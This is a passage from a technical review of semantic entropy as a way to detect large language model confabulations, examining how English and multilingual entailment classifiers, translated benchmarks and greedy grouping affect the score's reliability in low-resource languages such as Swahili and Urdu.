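# Multilingual entailment classifiers and the reliability of semantic entropy

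## Semantic entropy and the role of the entailment classifier

Semantic entropy measures how unsure a large language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, a program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that have the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. The score is low if nearly all the answers agree in meaning, even if their wording differs. It is high if the answers differ materially in meaning, and a user then has reason to doubt whichever answer they receive. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined it and extended it to paragraph-length text and to models whose internal probabilities are not available.

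A second, much smaller model, called an entailment classifier or natural language inference (NLI) model, is usually used to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. Most of the commonly used classifiers were trained on English examples, but people also ask language models questions in low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training. When semantic entropy performs worse in such a language, the cause is not obvious. The language model may be repeating errors that no measure of disagreement can detect, the classifier may be grouping the answers incorrectly, or the correctness labels used to test the score may be wrong.

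### Why wording inflates uncertainty

In information theory, the entropy of a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of that exact sentence. The model's uncertainty can therefore be measured by the entropy over sentences, but this measure treats every wording as a separate outcome, even when two wordings mean the same thing.

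Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. Combining the two answers that name Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33 nats. The difference of about 0.6 nats was uncertainty about phrasing, which few users care about. Worse, the entropy over strings would still be 0.94 nats if the three answers were "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with the same probabilities, so it can't distinguish a model that puts 0.9 on Paris from one that divides its probability among three cities.

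### From sampled answers to a score

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to each question from a single model at temperature 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the choice of words. Only the random seed changes between draws. They also draw one extra answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to the model's most likely output, and use the score to predict whether that answer is correct. Ten draws seem to be enough, since Kuhn and colleagues tried up to twenty and saw no significant gain beyond ten. They got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, a compromise between samples that barely vary and samples that are often wrong.

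The grouping procedure is greedy. The first answer starts a group. The program then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group and adds it to a group if the two answers entail each other (each follows from the other). An answer that matches no group starts a new one. For ten answers, the worst case is 45 pairs, or 90 calls to the classifier, because each pair needs a label in both directions. If all ten agree, nine pairs are enough.

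Comparing an answer with only one member of a group is safe as long as sameness of meaning is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A fallible classifier does not guarantee transitivity, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that the groups can then depend on the order of comparison.

The next step is to add up probabilities. Writing x for the question, the probability of a group c is the sum over the answers s that belong to it:

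P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), for all s in c

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution over groups:

SE(x) ≈ −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

Here P(Cᵢ | x) is the group's probability divided by the total for all the groups found, so that the values add up to one. The division is necessary because Farquhar and colleagues work with length-normalised probabilities. A long sentence tends to have a lower probability than a short one simply because there are more tokens to multiply. They therefore average the log-probability over the tokens where one would ordinarily sum it, and group totals computed in this way can exceed one. (The 2023 paper used a different estimate, the plain average of −ln p over the groups, in which a rare group weighs as much as a common one.)

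Some models do not disclose token probabilities at all. For these Farquhar and colleagues propose a discrete version, in which a group's probability is just its share of the samples. If nᵢ of the M answers fall in group i, then:

SE(x) = −Σᵢ (nᵢ / M) ln (nᵢ / M)

They found that the discrete version performs about as well as the probability-weighted one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) preferred the discrete version in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, partly because it avoids having to compare probabilities across answers of different lengths.

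Suppose we sample ten answers to the question "Which river flows through Vienna?" Seven name the Danube in various wordings, two name the Rhine and one names the Elbe. The discrete score is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If all ten had named the Danube, they would form one group with probability 1, and the score would be 0. Ten answers in ten separate groups would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Some papers, including *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), divide the score by this maximum so that it always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, the Vienna example scores 0.35.

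Once the ten answers have been generated, the discrete formula depends only on the group sizes, which the classifier determines. The probability-weighted version uses the language model's probability for each answer, but the classifier still determines which probabilities are added together.

### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

An entailment classifier takes two texts in a fixed order and outputs one of three labels. Entailment means that if the first text is true, the second must be true. Contradiction means that they cannot both be true. Neutral means that the second could be true or false if the first is true. Because the order matters, every pair of answers has two labels, one for each direction. Under the rule of two-way entailment, two answers count as having the same meaning only if both labels are entailment.

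| Question | Answer A | Answer B | A to B | B to A | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | The capital of France is Paris | entailment | entailment | yes |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | On 1 October 1998 | In 1998 | entailment | neutral | no |
| Who was Marie Curie? | A physicist | A woman born in Warsaw | neutral | neutral | no |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Rome | contradiction | contradiction | no |

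The BSkyB question is a real case from Farquhar and colleagues. The model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The procedure put these in separate groups, so the score flagged a correct answer as doubtful. The labels were strictly correct, since a full date gives more information than a year. But whether the difference matters depends on what the person asking wanted to know, which two-way entailment cannot take into account.

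The first row of the table also shows why implementations usually place the question before each answer. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it cannot entail that Paris is the capital of France, but after the question it means the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question before each of the two answers, join the two results with a separator, and run the classifier on the combined string, once in each order.

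To check how often the two-way rule gives the right result, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two English question sets. The rule agreed with their labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and in about 95% on CoQA, which consists of questions about a passage. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words, and agreement fell to 61% on a sample of 100 cases. The classifier was the same throughout, so its measured accuracy applies only to the kind of text it was tested on.

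Entailment classifiers can also fail on well-formed English. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, built 1,000 pairs of correct answers that state the same fact at very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming the capital. Entailment classifiers gave these pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. This need not conflict with the 92.7% on TriviaQA. Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that target a known weakness, whereas Kuhn and colleagues used the answers the model happened to produce, and models often answer trivia questions in much the same few words each time.

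### Testing the score and acting on it

Testing semantic entropy requires labelling the model's answer to each question as right or wrong. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. Such overlap is a poor guide for sentence-length answers, so Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two. Automatic labelling makes mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand on each dataset, their rule had labelled 96% of them accurately on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA.

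The usual summary of such a test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions, so adding half a nat to every score would not change it.

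Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over word sequences. Grouping answers by meaning therefore improves AUROC by roughly 0.1 in English with a competent entailment classifier.

With ten samples per question, Kuhn and colleagues found that the TriviaQA questions their largest model answered wrongly produced 3.89 groups on average, against 1.89 for those it answered correctly. Using only the number of groups as an uncertainty score, without probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for full semantic entropy. The probabilities contributed more on CoQA, where the count scored 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77. For short factual answers, then, the number of groups that the classifier produced carried most of the useful signal.

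The score is mainly used to decide when a system should abstain, withholding its answer if the uncertainty is above some threshold. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate this by discarding the most uncertain questions and computing the accuracy on the rest, which should rise as more questions are discarded. Results at a fixed threshold, unlike the AUROC, depend on the absolute size of the score. For example, a system that abstains above 0.5 nats would decline to answer the Vienna question even though seven of the ten samples were right. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, consider asking the user to clarify the question as well as abstaining, and Pishehvar and colleagues use the score to decide when a small model should hand over to a larger one.

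In all of these uses, semantic entropy misses wrong answers that a model gives consistently. It can detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, and these answers fall into separate groups. But a model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training data may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. The answers then form a single group and the score is 0, just as it is when the model consistently gives the correct answer.

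No classifier can fix the errors that arise when a model consistently repeats the same wrong answer, because grouping those answers together is correct. These errors still lower the measured AUROC, since they count as wrong answers with low uncertainty. A poor AUROC in some language is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a poor classifier. A model that consistently repeats its mistakes in that language would produce the same result even if the classifier labelled every pair of answers correctly.

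### Which classifiers researchers use

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model that analyses text rather than generating it. It had been further trained on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a large collection of human-labelled English sentence pairs. Farquhar and colleagues compared this classifier with general-purpose language models and, for sentence-length answers, chose GPT-3.5 with a written instruction because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. They kept DeBERTa for claims from biographies, where the answers were short. Because it missed slightly more entailments than the GPT models, they relaxed the rule for these claims and counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Kossen and colleagues likewise used DeBERTa for short answers and GPT-3.5 for long ones.

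The best-known results on longer answers, from 2024, did not depend on an MNLI classifier. Much of the later work has nonetheless returned to the 2023 setup, which is cheap and runs on open software. Pishehvar and colleagues group answers with deberta-large-mnli, the published version of DeBERTa-large trained on MNLI, and require an entailment probability above 0.5 in both directions. Vashurin and colleagues use the same model. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that compares 16 methods of detecting false output, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used roberta-large-mnli, a similar model trained on the same English data, because deberta-large-mnli did not run in their software environment. According to Hoche and colleagues, researchers have worked on better formulas for combining the comparisons but have used an existing component to make them. Hoche and colleagues regard that component as the main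 bottleneck.

These papers are only a sample of the field, and others make different choices. *BEACON* (2026) uses a smaller and newer DeBERTa model with the same two-way threshold of 0.5. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a DeBERTa variant for longer texts and invites others to substitute a stronger one. *VISTA* (2026) replaces the dedicated classifier with a general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers yes or no to whether one response covers the core claim of the other.

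*Anchor and Check* (2026) by default groups short answers only if they match exactly after the text is normalized. Using a small entailment classifier instead lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers by 0.011 to 0.026 on two question sets. So even in English, a classifier doesn't necessarily improve on string matching, at least when the answers are only a few words long.

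The English default matters more when the answers are in another language. *OpenHalDet* includes Belebele, a multilingual reading test, and Li and colleagues say they apply their version of each method consistently across datasets, so roberta-large-mnli presumably grouped the answers there too. Belebele is a mild case because the prompt asks only for the letter of a multiple-choice option. With free-form answers, the classifier would have to process the language itself. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were trained mostly on English text, both in their general training and in MNLI, so they are poorly equipped to compare two sentences in Swahili or Yoruba. That task calls for a multilingual classifier, whose accuracy varies by language.

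## How entailment classifiers learn other languages, and how accurate they are

Most entailment classifiers, including the multilingual ones, were trained largely on MNLI, which contains 392,702 English training pairs drawn from conversation, fiction, government reports and other genres. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis. Most languages have no comparable dataset, so a classifier for Swahili or Urdu has to learn entailment from English in some way.

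### Three routes from English

The simplest way to classify entailment in another language is to run an English-only classifier on the text. A typical candidate is Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, which has an accuracy of 0.90 on MNLI's English test set. A classifier first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and RoBERTa and the original DeBERTa have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens built from mostly English text. These vocabularies contain few Swahili words, so the tokenizer breaks the rest into short fragments about which the model has learned little. In an unfamiliar script, the fragments can be single letters or bytes. The classifier can still detect that two answers share a name or a number, but it has had almost no chance to learn that two different Urdu words mean the same thing. It should therefore behave rather like string matching, although this is an inference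 from how the models work, not a measurement.

The second route starts from a multilingual encoder, a model that turns text in many languages into vectors. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known, XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), which was trained to fill in missing words in web text from 100 languages. Developers then fine-tune the encoder on English pairs alone and apply it to the other languages, which is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. The method relies on the encoder giving a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so that what the classifier learns from English also applies to, for example, Swahili.

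XLM-R has a shared vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, so it splits foreign words into fewer pieces than an English-only model does. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a similar model from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens while keeping the model's total size constant, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. But a large vocabulary cannot make up for missing text. They estimate that a model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language, and XLM-R's training data included about 300 gigabytes of English, 5.7 of Urdu and 1.6 of Swahili, but only 0.1 of Oromo.

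The third route is to machine-translate the MNLI training pairs, keep their original labels, and fine-tune a multilingual encoder on the translated pairs, often in all the target languages at once. This gives the classifier labelled training examples in languages such as Swahili and Urdu, though their quality depends on the translation system.

Translated training pairs are of little use if the encoder can't represent the script. *IndicXNLI* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Kunchukuttan, 2022) fine-tuned mBERT, an older multilingual encoder, for 11 Indian languages. mBERT's original training included neither Assamese nor Odia, but it did include Bengali, which shares a script with Assamese. Odia has its own script. With English training pairs, mBERT scored 51% on Assamese and 34% on Odia, where guessing gives 33%. Translated training pairs raised Assamese to 71% but left Odia at 35%. mBERT scored 60%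 on the Odia test pairs when they were translated into English, so the pairs themselves were not impossibly hard. The most likely explanation is that mBERT's vocabulary could not represent Odia text.

### Accuracy in English, Swahili and Urdu

The standard test of a multilingual classifier is XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which measures how well a model trained in one language handles others. MNLI's test set was private, so the researchers collected new English pairs. They took 250 sentences from each of ten sources and asked crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Four more workers then labelled each pair, and the majority label became the official one. This gave 7,500 English pairs, 2,490 for development and 5,010 for testing. Professional translators put them into 14 other languages, including Swahili and Urdu, translating the premise and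 hypothesis separately so that neither would pick up context from the other. The researchers copied the labels from English.

The three labels are equally common, so random guessing has an accuracy of 33.3%. The table gives test accuracy in percent from the XLM-R paper and from *DeBERTaV3* (2021), which introduced mDeBERTa. mDeBERTa is a multilingual encoder trained on the same web text as XLM-R, with roughly half the parameters of the large XLM-R.

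| Classifier | Fine-tuned on | English | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | English pairs | 82.1 | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| XLM-R base | English pairs | 85.8 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| XLM-R large | English pairs | 89.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| XLM-R large | English and translated pairs | 89.1 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| mDeBERTa base | English pairs | 88.2 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| mDeBERTa base | English and translated pairs | 88.9 | 77.3 | 73.6 |

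The large XLM-R, trained on English pairs, mislabels about 11% of English test pairs and 26% of Swahili and Urdu ones. Training on translated pairs lowers the Swahili and Urdu error rates by about four percentage points. mDeBERTa is much smaller and does nearly as well, which is why *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) uses it for Burmese.

These figures are from 2019 and 2021, but accuracy in Swahili seems to have changed little since. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) tested a popular ready-made classifier, *mDeBERTa-v3-base-xnli-multilingual-nli-2mil7* (MoritzLaurer), whose training data covers 27 languages. On 600 XNLI test pairs per language, the classifier scored 89.0% in English and 74.2% in Swahili.

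In the same study, the mDeBERTa classifier scored 100% in English and 99.3% in Swahili on XNLI's development pairs, because those pairs were part of its training data. A ready-made XLM-R-large classifier scored 100% in English and 97.8% in Swahili on the test pairs. Ogunade suspects that it had been trained on those pairs too, although its documentation doesn't specify which parts of XNLI its developers used. Choosing a classifier for semantic entropy by its XNLI score could therefore favour one that had memorised the test pairs.

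### Languages outside XNLI

Swahili and Urdu are comparatively well served, since both appear in the training text of XLM-R and mDeBERTa. Results are much worse for languages absent from that text. For *AmericasNLI*, Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) had part of XNLI translated from Spanish into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua, Guaraní and Nahuatl. XLM-R base, fine-tuned on English, averaged 38.5% accuracy on these languages, about five points above the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three labels.

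Ebrahimi and colleagues tried two remedies. Continuing to train the encoder on plain text in the target language before fine-tuning it raised accuracy from 37% to 62% on Quechua and from 39% to 52% on Guaraní. It did not improve accuracy on Otomí, and the average reached only about 44%. Fine-tuning on machine-translated pairs brought the average to 49.1%, even though the translations were very poor.

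The Indian languages in *IndicXNLI* are an easier case because XLM-R's training text covers all 11 of them. After fine-tuning on English pairs, XLM-R scored between 61% (Punjabi) and 73% (Hindi). However, Aggarwal and colleagues created the test sentences by machine translation, and these may be easier to classify than sentences people or language models write.

Ogunade (2026) tested three ready-made classifiers on AfriXNLI, a translation of some XNLI pairs into 16 African languages that is part of the benchmark suite *IrokoBench* (2024). Ogunade excluded Swahili because of overlap with the training data. On the other 15 languages, mDeBERTa averaged 54.5%, XLM-R-large 52.3% and a small model called MiniLM 41.0%. By the same arithmetic as before, a classifier would score 54.5% if it labelled about a third of the pairs reliably and the rest at random. These scores may be slightly too high,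 since the classifiers' training data included many of the same pairs in other languages.

The two larger models nearly tie overall but differ widely on individual languages. mDeBERTa is 22 points better on Igbo and 20 on Shona, while XLM-R-large is 14.5 points better on Amharic and 12.7 on Oromo. In six of the 15 languages, the gap is more than ten points. Ogunade did not find out why. XLM-R's largest leads are in Amharic, Oromo, Xhosa and Hausa, all of which were in its training text, but mDeBERTa trained on the same text, so the languages in the training text can't alone explain the pattern. The models also differ in vocabulary and fine-tuning data. No multilingual classifier is best for African languages as a whole, so a developer needs to check each language separately.

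That check needs a reasonable number of examples. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, repeatedly drew random subsets of AfriXNLI and found that accuracy estimates varied widely at 50 to 100 pairs and settled at around 300. Sampling theory predicts roughly this pattern, since the standard error for a classifier that is right half the time is 7 points with 50 pairs and 3 points with 300. They also argue that small subsets systematically overstate accuracy, citing a Yoruba estimate that fell as the subset grew. Chance is a more natural explanation for that fall, because a random subset has the same expected accuracy as the full set. Under either explanation, their advice to use at least 300 pairs and report results for each label holds.

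Training an encoder on more text in a language helps a good deal. In *IrokoBench*, AfroXLMR-76L, which was made by continuing XLM-R's training on text in 76 mostly African languages, beat XLM-R-large by 16.1 points on average. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the encoder's training text, which developers can change, rather than from any inherent difficulty in these languages.

### How translation distorts the scores

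Nearly all of these numbers come from translated English sentences with labels copied from the originals. If the translation changes the meaning, the copied label may be wrong, and a classifier that judges the translated pair correctly will then be marked wrong. Conneau and colleagues checked for this problem in French and found little sign of it. Two bilingual annotators recovered the official label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French.

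French was a favourable choice. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asked native speakers to relabel 200 XNLI pairs in each of three languages. Their labels matched the official labels for 90.5% of the English pairs, but only 66.5% of the Hindi pairs and 60% of the Urdu pairs. In one Urdu example, the translator turned "a pretty scary day" into a beautiful day, so the premise no longer contradicted the hypothesis that the day was relaxing.

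Oddly, XLM-R matched the Urdu labels 74% of the time, while native speakers matched the same labels only 60% of the time. The native speakers may have made mistakes of their own when relabelling. XLM-R may also have relied on superficial cues that survive a bad translation. In every XNLI language, for example, a word for "no", "not" or "never" is one of the two strongest signs that a hypothesis is labelled a contradiction. In either case, 74% is an unreliable estimate of how well XLM-R understands Urdu.

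Agrawal and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the gap between English and low-resource languages. Their most striking result, a drop in the Swahili gap from 14.5 points to 3.8, comes from sentences that Google Translate put into Swahili and then back into English, so the classifier is processing English. A more relevant test leaves the machine translation in the target language. With a classifier trained on the original English pairs, the gap then falls from 16.6 to 12.0 points for Swahili and from 15.3 to 7.5 for Urdu. Machine translations tend to be literal, which probably makes them easier to classify, so the true gaps may lie between these figures. Bad translation could thus account for up to half of the apparent gap in Urdu and a smaller part in Swahili.

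Even a correct translation can mislead a classifier. Models trained on MNLI tend to predict entailment when the two texts share many words. A translator who works on the premise and the hypothesis separately may translate the same English word differently in each, which reduces the overlap. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* that this measurably affects accuracy. When they fine-tuned XLM-R on training pairs translated into Finnish, average accuracy on XNLI's development set rose from 81.0% to 83.4%. Accuracy in Swahili rose by almost four points, although the classifier had seen no labelled Swahili.

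Training on translated text of any kind produced the improvement, but it brought no clear benefit when Artetxe and colleagues tested on new pairs written directly in Spanish. The four points that translated training pairs add in the table above may therefore partly reflect a better fit to translated test sentences. That part of the gain would not carry over to semantic entropy, where the language model writes its sampled answers directly in Swahili.

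### From benchmark accuracy to grouping answers

Semantic entropy uses only one of the classifier's three labels, entailment. The two-way rule treats neutral and contradictory pairs the same, but confusing them lowers the classifier's benchmark score. A classifier that always distinguished entailment from non-entailment but guessed at random between neutral and contradiction would score 67% on XNLI and still group answers perfectly.

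Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. On 300 pairs, 100 for each label, one classifier might miss 50 of the 100 entailments and get everything else right. Another might find all 100 but also label 50 of the other 200 pairs as entailment. Both are 83% accurate, but the first has an entailment recall of 50% and no false positives, while the second has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 25%. We need to know these two rates for grouping answers, and overall accuracy doesn't determine either of them.

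Artetxe and colleagues counted how often XLM-R predicts each label after fine-tuning on English. It labelled 32.4% of the English development pairs as entailment, close to the true share of 33.3%. In the other 14 languages, the average fell to 27.0%, while the share labelled neutral rose from 33.2% in English to 37.8%. Even if every entailment label was correct, the classifier found at most 81% (27.0 / 33.3) of the true entailments in those languages, compared with at most 97% in English. The actual recall must be lower, because some of the labels were surely wrong.

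Multilingual classifiers won't necessarily miss entailments between sampled answers too, because these inputs are quite different from XNLI's. XNLI premises average roughly 17 to 28 tokens, depending on the language, and hypotheses about half that. Sampled answers to factual questions are often a name, a date or a short phrase, and implementations usually put the same question in front of both. "Which river flows through Vienna? The Danube" and "Which river flows through Vienna? The Rhine" share all but one word. If high overlap pushes a classifier towards entailment, the repeated question could produce false positives, whereas XNLI's separate translations produced misses. XNLI scores can't show which effect is stronger in a given language, so it would have to be measured on sampled answers.

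Comparing short factual answers also depends heavily on skills that XNLI barely isolates, such as distinguishing two numbers or two opposites. Artetxe and colleagues tested these skills in English and found that XLM-R trained on the original MNLI pairs scored 78.4% on pairs involving antonyms and 56.8% on numerical reasoning. When they trained it on English pairs that they had translated into Finnish and back, it became better at ignoring misleading word overlap and its average XNLI accuracy rose, but its scores on antonyms and numbers fell to 60.6% and 51.7%. Training that raises XNLI accuracy could therefore make a classifier worse at distinguishing "1989" from "1998".

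Many implementations require an entailment probability above 0.5, but this threshold gives less protection against doubtful labels if the classifier is overconfident. Ogunade measured overconfidence on the 15 African languages by finding the temperature that best corrects each classifier's probabilities. The temperature is the number by which the classifier's raw scores are divided before they are converted to probabilities, and a temperature of 1 means that no correction is needed. mDeBERTa needed 1.7, XLM-R-large 2.7 and MiniLM 4.1. With XLM-R-large, if the raw probabilities are 0.90 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other labels, the corrected probability of entailment is only 0.59. Applying the 0.5 threshold to raw probabilities therefore lets through many poorly supported labels.

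The mDeBERTa classifier outputs its three scores in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, and the XLM-R classifier outputs them in the reverse order. If someone swaps one for the other without changing the order the program expects, the program will treat contradictions as entailments and give no error message.

### Pairs in two languages

A language model asked a question in Swahili may give some answers in Swahili and others in English, so the classifier has to compare texts in different languages. XNLI could test such comparisons, since any premise can be paired with its hypothesis in any of the 15 languages, but Conneau and colleagues did not use it that way.

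*Self-Augmentation Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023) later found that mBERT is usually less accurate when the two texts are in different languages. It scored 82.3% when both texts were in English and 50.0% when both were in Swahili. With one text in each language, it scored 41.1% in one order and 54.2% in the other. The two-way rule needs a correct label in both orders, so the lower score matters most. Accuracy was higher for more closely related languages. With one text in English and the other in Spanish, mBERT scored 70.3% and 73.5% in the two orders, compared with 74.3% when both were in Spanish.

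The pattern is similar for paraphrase detection, where the classifier only judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) reports that mBERT was 93.7% accurate on English pairs, 74.2% on Korean pairs and about 67% on mixed-language pairs. Aggarwal and colleagues likewise found that pairs with an English premise and an Indian-language hypothesis were harder than pairs in a single language. mBERT is an old and weak encoder, so XLM-R and mDeBERTa may well do better on mixed-language pairs, but we can't tell how much better from their same-language scores.

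The most recent experiment used prompted language models instead of fine-tuned classifiers. In *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of texts from logical templates built on words such as "all", "some" and "no". They machine-translated the pairs into five languages and tested six models on 1,000 pairs for every combination of languages. The best model, Fanar-9B, scored 65% when both texts were in English. Its accuracy fell to 43.2% with an English premise and a Swahili hypothesis, and to 48.8% with a Swahili premise and an English hypothesis, but it scored 67.0% with a German premise and a French hypothesis.

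Some of the weaker models did better on mixed pairs than on English ones. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025), took this as a sign that mixing languages might improve reasoning. The 2026 version is more cautious and lists prompting effects, translation artefacts and problems in extracting the answers as possible causes. This caution seems right, because a model that scores below chance can improve to chance level just by no longer favouring the wrong label. Gemma-7B, for example, scored 17% in English, far below the 33% expected from guessing, and between 25% and 43% on mixed pairs.

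## How classifier errors split or merge groups of answers

A wrong label on one pair of answers doesn't always change the groups. The program skips many pairs, and under the two-way rule it makes no difference whether the classifier calls a pair neutral or contradictory. Other errors also affect where later answers go, because the program places each new answer based on the groups that already exist. Errors can cause over-splitting, which puts answers with the same meaning in different groups, or over-merging, which puts answers with different meanings in the same group.

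### Why the order of the answers can matter

In the greedy algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues, the first member of each group represents the group. The program compares each new answer with these representatives, starting with the oldest group, and adds it to the first group whose representative it matches in both directions.

Suppose someone asks a model in Swahili which country won the 2014 men's football World Cup, and three sampled answers come back: "Germany", "Ujerumani" (the Swahili name for Germany) and "Ujerumani (Germany)". If the classifier matches "Ujerumani (Germany)" with each of the other two but does not match "Germany" with "Ujerumani", the groups depend on which answer comes first.

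| First answer | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Ujerumani (Germany) | one group with all three answers |
| Germany | "Germany" with "Ujerumani (Germany)"; "Ujerumani" alone |
| Ujerumani | "Ujerumani" with "Ujerumani (Germany)"; "Germany" alone |

Two of the six possible orders give the correct single group, and the other four give two groups. The answers and the classifier's labels are the same in every case.

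Kuhn and colleagues say that this weakness caused no noticeable problem in practice, since the groups they inspected usually looked clear-cut. But the answers were in English, and their classifier correctly classified more than 92% of the pairs they checked. A less accurate classifier should produce inconsistent sets of three more often, although this is an inference.

Other implementations add their own kinds of order dependence. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, print code that compares each new representative with all the answers after it, including those that already have a group. A later match overwrites an earlier one. If the order is "Germany", "Ujerumani", "Ujerumani (Germany)", the third answer first joins "Germany" and then moves to "Ujerumani", whereas the algorithm above would leave it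 with "Germany". (The printed code has some indexing slips, so it is best read as a sketch.)

A program could avoid the problem by comparing all 45 pairs of ten answers and grouping any answers linked by a chain of matches. "Germany" and "Ujerumani" would then always end up together, because both match the third answer. But a single false match can also link two groups that should be separate.

### How missed matches create extra groups

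Suppose all ten answers to a question have the same meaning, so there should be one group. Let r be the probability that the classifier recognises entailment in one direction. If its errors in the two directions are independent, a pair passes the two-way rule with probability r². An answer starts a new group only if it matches none of the existing representatives. If errors on different pairs are also independent and there are k groups so far, this happens with probability (1 − r²)ᵏ. Applying this formula to the nine answers after the first gives the following results.

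| r | Pair passes | All ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 15% | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.0 |

A classifier that recognises 95% of entailments would still split the answers to three in five of these questions. The average number of groups rises more slowly than this might suggest, because each extra group gives later answers another representative to match.

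XLM-R's recall on XNLI was at most 97% in English and averaged at most 81% in the 14 other languages. If the same limits applied to sampled answers, the classifier would sort ten answers with the same meaning into at least 1.4 groups on average in English and at least 2.6 in the other languages. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the real rate of splitting.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, in two ways. First, the classifier's errors in the two directions of a pair are related. If it always fails in both directions or in neither, a pair passes with probability r instead of r². If it tends to fail in just one direction, the probability can be as low as 2r − 1. With r = 0.75, a pair passes between 50% and 75% of the time, and the average number of groups ranges from 3.2 at 50% to 2.2 at 75%. The lower pass rate is realistic when one answer contains more detail than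 the other, because the longer answer then entails the shorter one but not the reverse.

Correlation between errors on different pairs matters more. A classifier always gives the same label to the same two strings, and a language model often repeats its wording. If the ten answers use only two wordings, and the classifier fails to recognize them as equivalent, the answers will form two groups. Sampling ten more answers with the same wordings would still produce two groups.

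Errors may also cluster by question. Suppose a classifier matches every answer on three-quarters of the questions and none on the rest, perhaps because those questions concern names absent from its training data. Its recall is still 0.75, and the average number of groups is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25, close to the 3.0 in the table. But the classifier splits the answers to only a quarter of the questions, each into ten groups, whereas independent errors would split the answers to almost every question. So we can't predict how many questions a classifier will get wrong in a language from its recall alone, even if we know that recall exactly.

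### How different answers end up in one group

Over-merging happens only when the classifier predicts entailment where there is none. Shared wording is a likely cause, as when two answers are identical except that one names the Danube and the other the Rhine.

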